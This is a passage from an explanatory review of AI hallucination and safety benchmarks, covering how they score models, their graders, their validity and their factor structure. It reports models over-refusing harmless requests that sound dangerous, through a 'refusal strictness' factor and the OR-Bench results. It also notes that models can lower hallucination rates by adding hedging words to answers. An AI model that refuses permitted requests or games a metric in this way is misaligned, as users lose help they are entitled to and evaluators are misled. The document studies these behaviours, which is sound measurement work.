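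*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 350 short questions, some about invented things and some about real but little-known ones. For artworks and research papers, it used the same wording for both kinds, asking for example about the dimensions of a painting by a minor artist or who wrote a paper that does not exist. Models tended to decline the questions about invented items and to give wrong answers about the obscure real ones. *HalluHard* suggests that a little-known painting leaves some trace in a model's training data, enough to prompt a guess, while an invented one leaves none.

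In the same experiment, the effect of reasoning varied with the model. GPT-5.2 declined more often with reasoning on, especially on the little-known items, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend. A tester therefore cannot apply one correction for temptation to every model, because the same question may tempt some models more than others.

### Summaries and conversations

Vectara's leaderboard measures faithfulness to a supplied text. Each model receives an article and instructions to summarise it in at most 20% of its length, using only the information it contains. A detector called HHEM, which Vectara also sells, then gives the summary a score between 0 and 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and a model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that do.

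When a model refuses to summarise an article, Vectara leaves that article out of the model's hallucination rate. A refusal therefore has no direct effect on the rate, whereas on AA-Omniscience it lowers the rate by adding to the denominator and not to the errors. A model that refused the hardest articles would still be scored on an easier set, so Vectara also reports the share of articles each model summarised. At the launch of the current version, it ranked only models that had summarised at least 95%.

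Counting whole summaries also gives a model that writes longer summaries a higher rate than one that is equally accurate per statement. If a model gets 1% of its statements wrong, independently of one another, a summary with 10 statements has a 10% chance of containing at least one error, and a summary with 30 has a 26% chance. Vectara publishes average summary lengths alongside the rates, which lets readers spot the problem but does not correct for it.

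Vectara replaced its original collection of about 1,000 articles in late 2025 because the leading models had nearly the same scores at the top. The new collection has more than 7,700 articles, some of them far longer, ranging from news stories to a technical manual for an electronic device. Hallucination rates rose sharply, and the order of the models was surprising too. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, 3.3%, while Google's new and much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%.

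HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, tests long answers in conversation. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation has three turns, with a language model playing the user and asking a follow-up question after each of the first two answers. The model under test has to cite a source for every factual claim. In the first three domains, the testers sample five claims from each response, and a judging system searches the web for the cited source and reads it. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source does not exist as described or does not fully support what the model attributes to it. For programming, the judge looks for invented packages, functions and arguments, and counts the whole response as hallucinated if it finds even one.

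| Benchmark | Task | Denominator | Effect of declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | Short factual questions, from memory | Questions not answered correctly | Lowers the rate |
| Vectara | Summary of a supplied article | Summaries produced | The article drops out |
| HalluHard | Long answers with citations, over three turns | Claims with citations, or whole responses for programming | Adds no claim to check |

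On HalluHard, GPT-5 without reasoning hallucinated on 53% of legal claims and 91% of claims about research. These rates are so high in large part because the benchmark counts a true statement as a hallucination if its citation supports only part of it. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 with reasoning cited a faulty or nonexistent source in 28% of claims, but in 74% the source did not support the content of the claim.

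Errors can also carry over from one turn to the next. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 20% of its incorrect first-turn references later in the conversation, while Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 4%. These repeats violate the assumption of local independence, because a single mistake can count several times toward the hallucination rate.

### The same models on different leaderboards

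Four models from 2025 have rates on both AA-Omniscience and HalluHard, and three of them also appear in Vectara's launch results.

| Model | AA-Omniscience, version 1 | HalluHard, average | Vectara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 79.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 65.6% | above 10% |
| GPT-5 | 81% (high effort) | 64.8% (medium effort), 71.8% (no reasoning) | above 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 61.9% | 13.6% |

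With GPT-5 at medium effort, the two complete columns, AA-Omniscience and HalluHard, rank the four models in opposite orders. Haiku has the lowest rate on AA-Omniscience and the highest on HalluHard, while Gemini 3 Pro has the highest on AA-Omniscience and the lowest on HalluHard. With GPT-5's reasoning switched off, GPT-5 and Sonnet swap places on HalluHard, but five of the six pairs of models are still reversed. Chance could explain the result, since two unrelated rankings of four models have a 1 in 24 chance of being exact opposites, and the effort settings do not match. Still, anyone who chose the model with the lowest AA-Omniscience rate would have picked the one that hallucinated most in HalluHard's long, cited answers.

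The two-trait account could plausibly explain the reversal. The rate on AA-Omniscience depends heavily on a model's tendency to answer. HalluHard requires long answers, and Fan and colleagues found that models abstain much less in these than on short questions. A model that answers anyway can avoid errors only by knowing the literature, which favours larger models. Within the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families, the average rate fell with each step up in size. But the reversal does not prove the account, because HalluHard also tests how well a model remembers and matches citations, which could be a separate skill.

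Vectara's results don't closely match either order. Sonnet and GPT-5 both had hallucination rates above 10%, which is not precise enough to rank them. Flash-Lite did better than Gemini 3 Pro, so the more capable model was not the more faithful one. Fan and colleagues argue that tests of this kind depend on whether a model can obey an instruction to use only the supplied text, and so may not cleanly measure a tendency to hallucinate.

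Turning on web search can reverse the order of two models on the same benchmark. On HalluHard without search, GPT-5.2 with reasoning had an average hallucination rate of 54% and Claude Opus 4.5 had 60%. With search, Opus had the lower rate, 30% against 38%. Fan and colleagues think that the kind of source explains much of this. GPT-5.2 retrieved more research papers, many of which exist only as PDFs that the models could not open from a link, while Opus relied more on encyclopaedic pages. If so, part of Opus's lead came from citing pages that it could read. Search did not help Opus on programming, where its rate was 26% without search and 29% with it.

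Reasoning effort can also change the order of models. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46% with no reasoning, 29% at low effort, 34% at medium and 26% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed between 45% and 46% at all three levels tested. The gap between the two models ranged from almost nothing to about 20 points depending on GPT-5.2's setting, so a rate reported without an effort setting is incomplete.

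### Who marks the answers

All three benchmarks use software to grade answers. The instructions that Artificial Analysis wrote for its grader require fine distinctions. If the reference answer is "100 million", then "100.2 million" is correct. If the reference is a profit of 28 million dollars, then "28.1 million" is only partially correct. If the reference is version 1.5.0 of a software library, then "1.5" is incorrect, even though it matches the first two numbers. The denominator of the hallucination rate includes both partially correct and incorrect answers, but the numerator includes only incorrect ones, so a slightly stricter grader raises the rate.

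The grader's instructions also cover hedging. In one example, a model is asked which philosopher proposed a famous thought experiment and answers that it does not know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The grader has to mark this response as not attempted, even though Ginet is the reference answer. This agrees with the strict definition of hallucination, and it means that a model can keep its hallucination rate down by adding a few words of uncertainty.

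Grading errors matter most when the reported hallucination rate is low. If the grader had wrongly marked two correct answers in every hundred as incorrect, fixing those mistakes would lower Opus 5.5's rate by about three percentage points from roughly 50%, and Gemini 4 Carbon's by about four points from roughly 11%. At a rate of 4%, a few grading errors could account for most of the reported hallucinations.

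Artificial Analysis has changed its grader more than once. For the launch it chose a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with manual marking better than the three alternatives it tried, including GPT-5. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced a later Gemini model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and also changed the graders of two other benchmarks. Most models moved by less than a point on the overall index, and the leaders stayed the same. Hallucination rates could still have changed much more, because at the current weight of 5%, a model's rate would have to change by 20 percentage points to move the index by one point.

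For long answers, the grader has to read and interpret sources, and even people disagree about whether a source supports a claim. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check more than 120 claims from ten HalluHard responses about research papers, which took about ten hours. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of judgments about content. The automatic judge's verdicts matched their consensus on 87.9%, compared with 84.9% for an OpenAI model with web search and 81.8% for SAFE, an older method that reads only search snippets. The judge's lead over the OpenAI model is about four claims, too few to show that it is better. All three methods matched the students at least 94% of the time on whether the cited source existed, which is simpler to check.

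High agreement with people does not guarantee that a grader ranks models correctly, though an imperfect grader can still get the order right. Suppose a grader catches 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 10% of sound claims. Two models with true hallucination rates of 10% and 20% will then appear to have rates of 18% and 26%, which narrows the gap but keeps the order. Now suppose the better model writes in a style that is hard to check, and the grader wrongly flags 20% of its sound claims. Its apparent rate rises to 27%, and it ranks below the worse model. To trust the order, we need to know that the grader makes similar mistakes for every model, and ten responses are too few to show that.

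Automatic graders of summaries do poorly on difficult cases. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) took summaries by ten language models, chose those on which automatic detectors had disagreed, and had human experts annotate them. Even the best detectors were right only about half the time. This figure understates their accuracy on ordinary summaries, but the contested ones may decide which of two good models with similar scores ranks higher. For *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, a broader comparison, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied six groups of detection metrics to the output of 37 language models. The metrics often failed to match human judgments, though grading by GPT-4 did best overall.

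One remedy is to show the grader some human judgments. Tamber, Bao and colleagues did this in 2025 with FaithJudge, in which a language model sees the hallucinations that people have marked in other summaries of an article before it judges a new one. This should help most with errors that many models make about the same passage. But the leaderboard can then use only articles that people have annotated, a much smaller collection than Vectara's.

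A grader may also favour models from its own family. To reduce this bias, Artificial Analysis uses judges from three developers for another of its benchmarks, which involves business documents, but AA-Omniscience has a single OpenAI grader. That choice is defensible, because comparing a short answer with a reference leaves less room for bias than judging a business report. The risk is greater in HalluHard, because GPT-5-mini both wrote the research and medical questions and serves as the judge, which has to interpret whole passages.

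### From a rank to a trait

Leaderboards still provide some evidence about answering tendency, and large gaps provide the most. A hallucination rate is a weighted average of how often a model guesses wrongly on the different kinds of question it misses. In the example with P, Q and R, identical behaviour could produce any rate between 30% and 80%, depending on what the model knew, but never 4%. To score 4%, Gemini 4 Argon must have avoided wrong answers on nearly every kind of question that made up a substantial part of its misses. Unless GPT-6.2 Astra missed entirely different kinds of question, the gap between Argon's 4% and Astra's 59% reflects a difference in how the two models respond when they lack an answer, at least under instructions to be careful. The gap between 50% for Opus 5.5 and 59% for Astra does not imply such a difference, because a different mix of missed questions could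 easily produce it.

Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with published parameter counts, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. If the rate depended only on how much a model knows, it should have fallen as knowledge grew. Something else must affect it, and an obvious candidate is how developers train their models to answer or decline.

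The results by subject are harder to interpret, because the net score rises with knowledge as well as restraint. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science. Grok 4 Fast was sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Models could be cautious in some subjects and reckless in others, but a model could also lead in health because it knows more medicine. Jackson and colleagues warn that their grouping of models by knowledge and reliability "should not be assumed to generalize to other scenarios or question sets".

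To find out whether restraint carries over from one subject to another, a researcher would need to know which questions each model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined, and then compare the models on questions they all miss. If P misses every question that Q misses, the two share 500 missed questions. Each would give 200 wrong answers on those questions, and the apparent difference between them would disappear.

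## Do benchmarks that claim to measure hallucination agree?

If models have a general tendency to hallucinate, tests that claim to measure it should rank them in a similar order. AA-Omniscience and HalluHard ranked four models in opposite orders, but four models are too few to settle the question. Several research teams have compared more tests, more models or both.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

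We can learn what a test measures by looking at what it correlates with. Convergent validity means that measures of the same thing agree, so two anxiety questionnaires should rank people similarly. Discriminant validity means that a measure agrees less with measures of other things. If an anxiety questionnaire ranked people exactly as a vocabulary test did, we would doubt that it measured anxiety. A hallucination test needs both. If it ranks models the same way a mathematics test does, a buyer who already has the mathematics scores learns nothing new from it.

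Two tests can also agree because they use the same method. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to detect this. Researchers measure every trait by every method and compare the correlations. The invented figures below are for two traits, hallucination and reasoning, each measured once with multiple-choice questions and once with free-form answers graded by a language model.

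| | Hallucination, free answers | Reasoning, multiple choice | Reasoning, free answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Hallucination, free answers | | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Reasoning, multiple choice | | | 0.65 |

Here the two hallucination tests correlate at 0.60 and the two reasoning tests at 0.65, although their formats differ. Tests that share only a format correlate at 0.35, and tests that share neither trait nor format correlate at 0.20. Testers want this pattern because it suggests that the trait affects the ranking more than the format does. If the two values of 0.35 were 0.70, the format would have the larger effect.

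### How similarly hallucination tests rank models

*CrossCheckGPT* (2024) presents a way to rank models by how much they hallucinate without using reference answers. It checks each sentence a model writes against other models' passages on the same topic, on the assumption that independent models rarely invent the same falsehood. To evaluate the method, its developers collected scores on established benchmarks. They also correlated nine of these benchmarks with one another using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank the models identically, −1 when the orders are opposite, and around 0 when they are unrelated.

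The 36 correlations ranged from −0.72, between the trivia quiz TriviaQA and the news-summarising task XSum, to 0.67, between two parts of the same benchmark, HaluEval. TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, correlated at −0.50 with HaluEval's question-answering part. The average correlation was 0.06, or 0.18 without XSum, which correlated negatively with seven of the other eight benchmarks.

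These figures rest on very few models. The developers selected ten, and the printed values are consistent with correlations across only nine. With nine models, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 in either direction before chance is an unlikely explanation, and only one of the 36 does. A true correlation of 0.5 could easily have come out near zero. The models were also similar, since all ten had about seven billion parameters and nine were built on Llama 2 or Mistral 7B. When models differ little, noise affects their ranking more, which pushes correlations towards zero.

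Ravichander and colleagues compared 14 models that differed far more, from the small RedPajama 3B to GPT-4. The models' published utility scores put them in nearly the same order for summarising an article as for simplifying a text, with a rank correlation of about 0.93. The ranking for biographies, which the models wrote from memory, was less similar, correlating at about 0.73 with summarising and 0.77 with simplifying.

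Refusals account for part of that gap. Llama 2 70B answered only 65% of the requests for biographies, so it ranks tenth on utility, but it ranks fourth if we count only the false facts in the biographies it did write. If we rank models by hallucination score alone, their ranking on biographies correlates at about 0.79 with their ranking on summarising and 0.93 with their ranking on simplifying. In this group, models that were more faithful to a supplied text also tended to make fewer errors from memory.

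Other tasks in the same benchmark showed no such agreement. On yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, senators and flight connections, RedPajama 3B had the lowest hallucination score, 39%, and GPT-4 one of the highest, 86%. The ranking on these questions correlates with the ranking for biographies at about −0.4. The design may have helped some weak models. The right answer was always "yes" for primes and always "no" for the other two topics, so a model that habitually said "no" would have done well on two of the three. For invented software packages, all 14 models scored between 0% and 7%, too close together for their order to mean much.

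*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests for different kinds of hallucination in small worlds made from grid-based games, chess positions and the files on a computer. A program tracks the complete state of each world, so it can mark every answer. Perceptual questions are about what is currently visible to the model, memory questions are about what happened earlier, and causal questions are about what an action would lead to. In the games and file tasks, the evidence doesn't support any answer to some questions, and the model should say so.

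In chess, OpenAI's o3-mini was wrong on 1.3% of questions about a board it could see, but on 20.8% of questions that required it to follow a game from memory. GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning on, was wrong on 7.3% and 75.0%. These gaps could mean only that memory questions are harder. But Claude Opus 4.6, also with reasoning on, was wrong on 22.7% of questions about the visible board and 2.1% of those from memory, which is stronger evidence against a single trait. In the file tasks, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.9% of perceptual questions and 23.1% of questions it should have declined to answer.

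Liu and colleagues conclude that these errors come from distinct failures rather than a single capability. Reversals like the one between o3-mini and Opus support that view, but models that make more errors of one type also tend to make more of another. Across the 18 model settings tested in chess, perceptual and memory errors have a rank correlation of about 0.85. Across 15 settings in the grid-based games, perceptual and causal errors correlate at about 0.44. Some of this correlation may come from the set-up, because reasoning models had up to 16,000 tokens (word fragments) to think, while the others had only 256 for their answer. *HalluWorld* also counts every false answer as a hallucination, including a miscounted capture in chess, which many people would call a reasoning error.

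### A hallucination ranking that is almost an accuracy ranking

Replacing the questions is a milder change than replacing the task. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) describes a system that retrieves Wikipedia passages and has a language model write questions that the passages answer. The system discards a question if an automatic check finds that the passage does not support the answer. From the rest, it selects hard questions that differ from existing ones and on which some models succeed and others fail. The paper compares the resulting ranking of models with that of an established leaderboard, which combines TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

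Of the 190 possible pairs of the 20 models, 77.9% ranked in the same order on the old and new questions. Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.567. Part of the disagreement is noise, because separate runs of the new system agreed with one another at an average τ of only about 0.74. The models were also hard to separate, since all but the weakest of the 14 in the main comparison scored between 85.6% and 92.9%.

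The new ranking agreed most closely with the tests that ask for plain facts. Its correlation was τ = 0.695 with SimpleQA and 0.653 with TriviaQA, but only 0.289 with TruthfulQA, which could be due to chance.

Deniz and colleagues score a response as free of hallucination if the model answers correctly or declines. Models declined only 2.28% of the questions on average, and none declined much more than 10%, so nearly all the credit came from correct answers. Ranking the models by accuracy on the questions they attempted hardly changed the order (τ = 0.934). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 came first and second, although both had high hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, which leaves correct answers out of the rate's denominator.

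These results are good evidence that factual knowledge carries over to new questions, but they provide almost none about answering tendency because the models so rarely abstained.

### One shared trait or two

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety, using up to 1,000 items from each. They assigned each benchmark a concept, such as knowledge, reasoning, refusal or bias, based mainly on what its creators said it measured. Existing benchmarks do not cover every concept with every method, so they could not fill in a complete multitrait-multimethod matrix. They instead compared the average rank correlation between benchmarks with the same concept to the average between benchmarks with different concepts.

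The team first excluded eight benchmarks. On four, the best models barely outscored the middling ones. On the other four, scores seemed to depend on whether a model followed the answer format. One of these required one-word replies, but 52 of its questions had two-word answers, and 47 of the 53 models got all 52 wrong.

Capability benchmarks passed the convergent test but mostly failed the discriminant one. Knowledge benchmarks ranked models similarly to one another, but also similarly to reasoning benchmarks. Safety benchmarks often failed the convergent test. Many correlations among the benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, for detecting unsafe content and for bias were close to zero or negative.

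Two benchmarks can produce similar rankings without depending on the same trait, so Desai and colleagues also examined individual answers on 37 benchmarks that score each item as right or wrong. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid 20% of the answers and fitted the one-parameter IRT model to the rest in two ways. One version gave each language model a single trait level for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate level for each. They then compared the two versions' AUROC in predicting the hidden answers. If using separate traits hardly improves the AUROC, one trait describes both benchmarks about as well as two.

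| Benchmarks compared | Average gain from two traits |
|---|---|
| Knowledge with knowledge | 0.002 |
| Knowledge with reasoning | 0.011 |
| All capability pairs with the same concept | 0.012 |
| All safety pairs with the same concept | 0.032 |
| Refusal with over-refusal | 0.062 |

Using two traits instead of one helped more for safety benchmarks than for capability benchmarks, which fits the weak correlations. The gain was largest when refusal, where a model should turn down harmful requests, was paired with over-refusal, where it should accept harmless requests that sound dangerous. But a large gain doesn't always mean there are two traits. Models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal, as we would expect if a single readiness to refuse raised one score and lowered the other. The shared version of the IRT model cannot represent such a trait, because it assumes that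 a higher trait level improves performance on both benchmarks. Similarly, in a hallucination benchmark that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, a readiness to answer could raise a model's score on the answerable questions and lower it on the unanswerable ones.

Only one of the 56 benchmarks, TruthfulQA, is about truthfulness, and Desai and colleagues assigned it to knowledge, following HELM, an earlier collection of benchmarks. Their data also include summaries of news articles, but they scored these with ROUGE-2, which counts the two-word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary and does not check whether its statements are supported. The study therefore does not test whether hallucination benchmarks converge, and its finding about safety concepts applies to hallucination only by analogy. The study does suggest that TruthfulQA, in its multiple-choice form, behaves much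 like a test of knowledge. The gain of 0.002 for knowledge is the average over six pairs of benchmarks, three of which include TruthfulQA.

### Agreement that comes from the format

Desai and colleagues then asked whether benchmarks agree because they share a concept or because they share a scoring format. They distinguished three formats, which were multiple-choice questions, free answers that must match a reference exactly, and free answers graded by a language model. In a regression on benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (β = 0.275 against 0.138). When they reduced the formats to two, graded by a language model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

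The coefficients are hard to interpret because format and concept overlap heavily in these data. Every benchmark graded by a language model was about refusal, and all but one of the refusal benchmarks were graded this way. The exception uses multiple-choice questions, and it grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks rather than with the other refusal benchmarks. This supports the format explanation, but it is a single case.

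The team's comparison of bias benchmarks has a better design, because several of the benchmarks measure both racial and gender bias. A benchmark's gender bias score agreed better with its own racial bias score than with another benchmark's gender bias score. The opposite should have happened if the kind of bias determined the ranking.

Changing the format of a fixed set of puzzles gives a more direct test. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave models 200 text versions of Raven's matrices, in which the solver works out a pattern and fills in the missing cell. With eight options to choose from, Grok 4 Fast solved 69% and GPT-5 solved 54%. When the models had to write the answer themselves, the ranking reversed, with GPT-5 solving 60.5% and Grok 4 Fast 55.5%.

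The closest agreements between hallucination tests also involve shared methods. *CrossCheckGPT* reports a correlation of 0.67 between two parts of HaluEval, both of which ask a model to recognise hallucinations in text it is shown. Ravichander and colleagues scored both summarising and simplifying by having GPT-3.5 split the output into separate facts and judge whether the source supported each one. Any bias in GPT-3.5 towards a particular model would have improved that model's scores on both tasks and raised the correlation between them.

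*CrossCheckGPT* reports an example of such favouritism. Vicuna, which is built on Llama 2, had a lower hallucination score than Mistral (42.9% against 45.7%) when the comparison passages came only from Llama 2-based models. Mistral had the lower score (41.8% against 45.0%) when the passages came only from Mistral-based models. Two tests that both used Llama-based checkers could therefore agree that Vicuna hallucinates less, even if neither measured hallucination correctly.

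### General capability

Better models tend to do better at almost everything, so hallucination tests could agree just because they all reflect general capability. Haznitrama and colleagues used factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions that explain the correlations between scores on ten standard benchmarks across 156 models. They found a single general factor. A new test on which capable models do well will correlate with all ten benchmarks, whatever it was meant to measure.

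BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, may partly measure reasoning ability. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and then asks who is strong. The correct option is "not answerable". A model may choose John because it stereotypes or because it reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A hallucination test built from difficult questions can have the same problem, since a model can do well on it by knowing the answers.

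To see what two tests share beyond general capability, researchers can calculate a partial correlation. If x and y are the two tests and g is a measure of capability, the formula is

r(x, y given g) = (r_xy − r_xg × r_yg) / √((1 − r_xg²)(1 − r_yg²)).

Suppose two hallucination tests correlate at 0.60, and each correlates with capability at 0.75. Controlling for capability reduces the correlation between the tests to about 0.09, so capability accounts for almost all of their agreement. If each test correlates with capability at only 0.30, the same control reduces the correlation only to 0.56, and something other than capability must account for most of the agreement.

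Desai and colleagues did not make this correction, but they suggest that future studies remove the part of each benchmark's scores that the first principal component predicts, and then correlate what is left. The correction would probably matter a great deal for *SSP-Bench*, where the ranking closely follows accuracy, and less for AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate, which was not consistently lower for larger models.

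Correcting the figures for capability would also remove the effect of knowledge, which is one of the main reasons some models make fewer false statements than others. The correction makes sense for a researcher who wants to isolate a model's tendency to answer. A hospital that wants the model that will make the fewest errors should use the uncorrected figures, because it benefits from a model's knowledge as much as from its caution.

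### Low agreement and concepts with real parts

Weak correlations do not prove that the tests are bad. Desai and colleagues decline to draw that conclusion about safety benchmarks because a concept such as safety may have several parts and may depend on the task, the user and the setting. Their example is the Apgar score for assessing newborns, a formative index whose five signs need not correlate.

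An average over many hallucination tests could be useful without being evidence of a trait. The best version of the *CrossCheckGPT* method correlated at 0.82 with the models' average rank across the established benchmarks, compared with 0.57 for the best single benchmark. This suggests that the method is a good substitute for running the whole set. But those benchmarks barely correlated with one another, so predicting their average does not show that they measure the same thing.

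Researchers can excuse any poor result by saying that a concept has several parts, so this claim needs its own test. If the parts are real, benchmarks of the same part should agree once researchers separate them. Deniz and colleagues found this pattern in their safety data. An established safety score, averaged over nine tests, had almost no relation to models' behaviour on newly written harmful requests (τ = −0.016). Seven of the tests checked whether a model refused harmful requests, and two looked for harmful language in its output. The average of the seven refusal tests alone correlated with the new results at τ = 0.670, so the low figure came from combining the two kinds of test.

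Researchers could split hallucination in the same way, into errors of memory and departures from a document. If the two are separate, two memory tests should agree even when their formats differ, and they should agree less with tests of faithfulness to a document, even in the same format. Ravichander and colleagues' results do not show this pattern. Summarising and simplifying test the same skill and share a grader, and their hallucination scores correlate at about 0.91. But scores for biographies, which are written from memory and checked by a different procedure, correlate with those for simplifying at about 0.93. The study covered only 14 models of very unequal ability, so general capability could have produced both correlations.

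## What item-level models find when fitted to many language models

A correlation between total scores on two benchmarks shows that they rank models similarly, but not which questions produce the agreement. To identify those questions, researchers need item-level data, which is a table with a row for each model, a column for each question, and the model's score on that question in each cell.

Two models with similar overall scores can still differ on many individual questions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared 134 models on about 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. It found 41 pairs of models with estimated traits so close that a 40-item test could not separate them on any of the eight benchmarks. The two models in a typical pair got different marks on 1,052 questions, about a fifth of the total. Some of these differences are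 noise, since a model does not always give the same answer twice, but no two models in the study differed on fewer than 284 questions.

### What the separate answers add

Item-level data help determine how many traits a test measures, which is called its dimensionality. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends item factor analysis, which applies factor analysis to individual questions rather than benchmark scores. Each group of items that the same models tend to pass or fail suggests a factor, and an item's loading is the strength of its connection to that factor. A factor can reflect the trait the tester meant to measure, but it can also reflect the format of the questions or the leak of test questions into some models' training data.

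The separate answers also help identify bad items. A question that every model passes contributes nothing to the ranking. If strong models fail a question more often than weak ones, the reference answer is probably wrong or the wording ambiguous. Good items also differ in how well they distinguish between models. Within each of the eight safety benchmarks, the most discriminating items had roughly ten times the discrimination of the least discriminating.

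Finally, item-level models attach a margin of error to each model's trait estimate. In the two-parameter model, an item with discrimination a, which a language model passes with probability P, supplies this much information about that model:

I = a² × P × (1 − P).

The standard error of the estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. If a test has 100 items with a discrimination of 1, and a model has a 50% chance of passing each, the total information is 25 and the standard error is 0.2. If the items are easier and the chance is 88%, the standard error rises to 0.31, and the test would need about 240 such items to bring it back to 0.2. A long test can therefore be imprecise for the best models, which pass most of the items and which buyers most want to compare.

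### A truthfulness factor in safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one response per question from up to 192 chat models on eight benchmarks, with sampling randomness set to zero. Five of the benchmarks contain harmful requests that a model should refuse. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that sound harmful, which a model should answer. Health-ORSC covers health requests whose harm depends on context, and the eighth benchmark is TruthfulQA. They fitted a separate two-parameter model to each benchmark, which gave every language model eight trait estimates. They then ran a factor analysis on the estimates for the 134 language models with a valid score on every item.

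A single factor explained 47% of the variance between models and fitted badly. Its RMSEA, an index of misfit that should be below about 0.06, was 0.32. Two factors explained 69% of the variance, and three explained 77%. The CFI, another index of fit, first passed its usual threshold of 0.95 with three factors, reaching 0.97. One general safety trait therefore does not adequately explain how models differ on these tests.

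The team named the three factors refusal strictness, contextual harm and truthfulness. Strict models did well on three of the benchmarks of harmful requests and badly on OR-Bench-Hard, because they also refused harmless requests. The contextual harm factor links Health-ORSC with AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, and correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65. The truthfulness factor links TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, the remaining set of harmful requests. Its correlation with refusal strictness is 0.01, so knowing how strict a model is would not help predict how truthful it is.

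The evidence for more than one factor is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. One version of a standard test for the number of factors retained three, and another retained two. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a model with several traits directly to the answers, one criterion also selected two. Adding a second trait made predictions much more accurate for language models left out of the fit. A third added about half as much improvement, and a fourth added little. The team treats "at least two" as the firm conclusion.

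### Whether that factor is hallucination

A model that fails a TruthfulQA question has usually hallucinated under the strict definition, because it has stated a popular falsehood as fact. But it probably learned the falsehood from people who believe it, which is different from inventing a birth date for an obscure painter. A model that fails a Do-Not-Answer question has complied with a request it should have declined, and its response may be entirely accurate. A factor that connects these two tests therefore cannot simply be a tendency to make false statements.

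It is hard to say what the tests have in common. Models might do better on both because they were trained more carefully or are more capable, or a habit of qualifying every answer might score higher with both automatic markers. The study cannot rule out capability as the explanation because none of its benchmarks is a plain test of knowledge. The team describes its factor names as summaries of the loadings, "not necessarily validated constructs".

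The factor is also defined by only two benchmarks, whose correlation is 0.52. If the factor is all they have in common, their loadings must multiply to 0.52. Loadings of 0.72 and 0.72 would fit, meaning the factor reflects both benchmarks equally, but so would 0.90 and 0.58, meaning it mostly reflects one of them. A third test of truthfulness would have helped to settle which is right.

The correlation of 0.01 between the refusal and truthfulness factors averages over the relationships between individual benchmarks, so it does not guarantee that every measure of refusal is unrelated to every measure of truthfulness. For example, models that refused more of the requests in AHB, a benchmark of harmful requests in unusual styles that belongs to the refusal factor, tended to be less truthful on TruthfulQA. The correlation was −0.56, slightly stronger than the correlation of 0.52 within the truthfulness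 factor.

TruthfulQA marks are also noisy. When the team put the same questions to the same service again, the mark typically changed on 25% of TruthfulQA items, compared with 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items. TruthfulQA's marker scores an answer by its similarity to reference answers, so a small change in wording can turn a pass into a fail. A model's total score is much steadier. If the changes were independent, its score on 817 questions would typically move by less than two percentage points between runs.

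Two months after the first collection, one service's marks differed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, where ordinary variation would have produced about 2%. The team concluded that the behaviour behind that model's name had changed. A trait that is stable in a fixed model can therefore still be a poor guide to how a service will later behave under the same name.

### Misconceptions among 5,055 models

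Huang and Gu (2026), in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, studied a much larger set of 5,055 models. They analysed the models' answers to 858 questions from Metabench, a short test drawn from six popular benchmarks. The questions include 154 from TruthfulQA, 96 from the general knowledge test MMLU, 145 from the science test ARC and 237 arithmetic problems from GSM8K. The rest test common sense.

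Huang and Gu used three factors because the resulting structure stayed much the same when they split the data at random. The arithmetic problems loaded most strongly on the first factor, the common-sense questions on the second, and the TruthfulQA questions on the third, which Huang and Gu called "misconception resistance". This partly fills the gap in the safety study, because if TruthfulQA measured only what MMLU and ARC measure, we would not expect its questions to dominate a separate factor.

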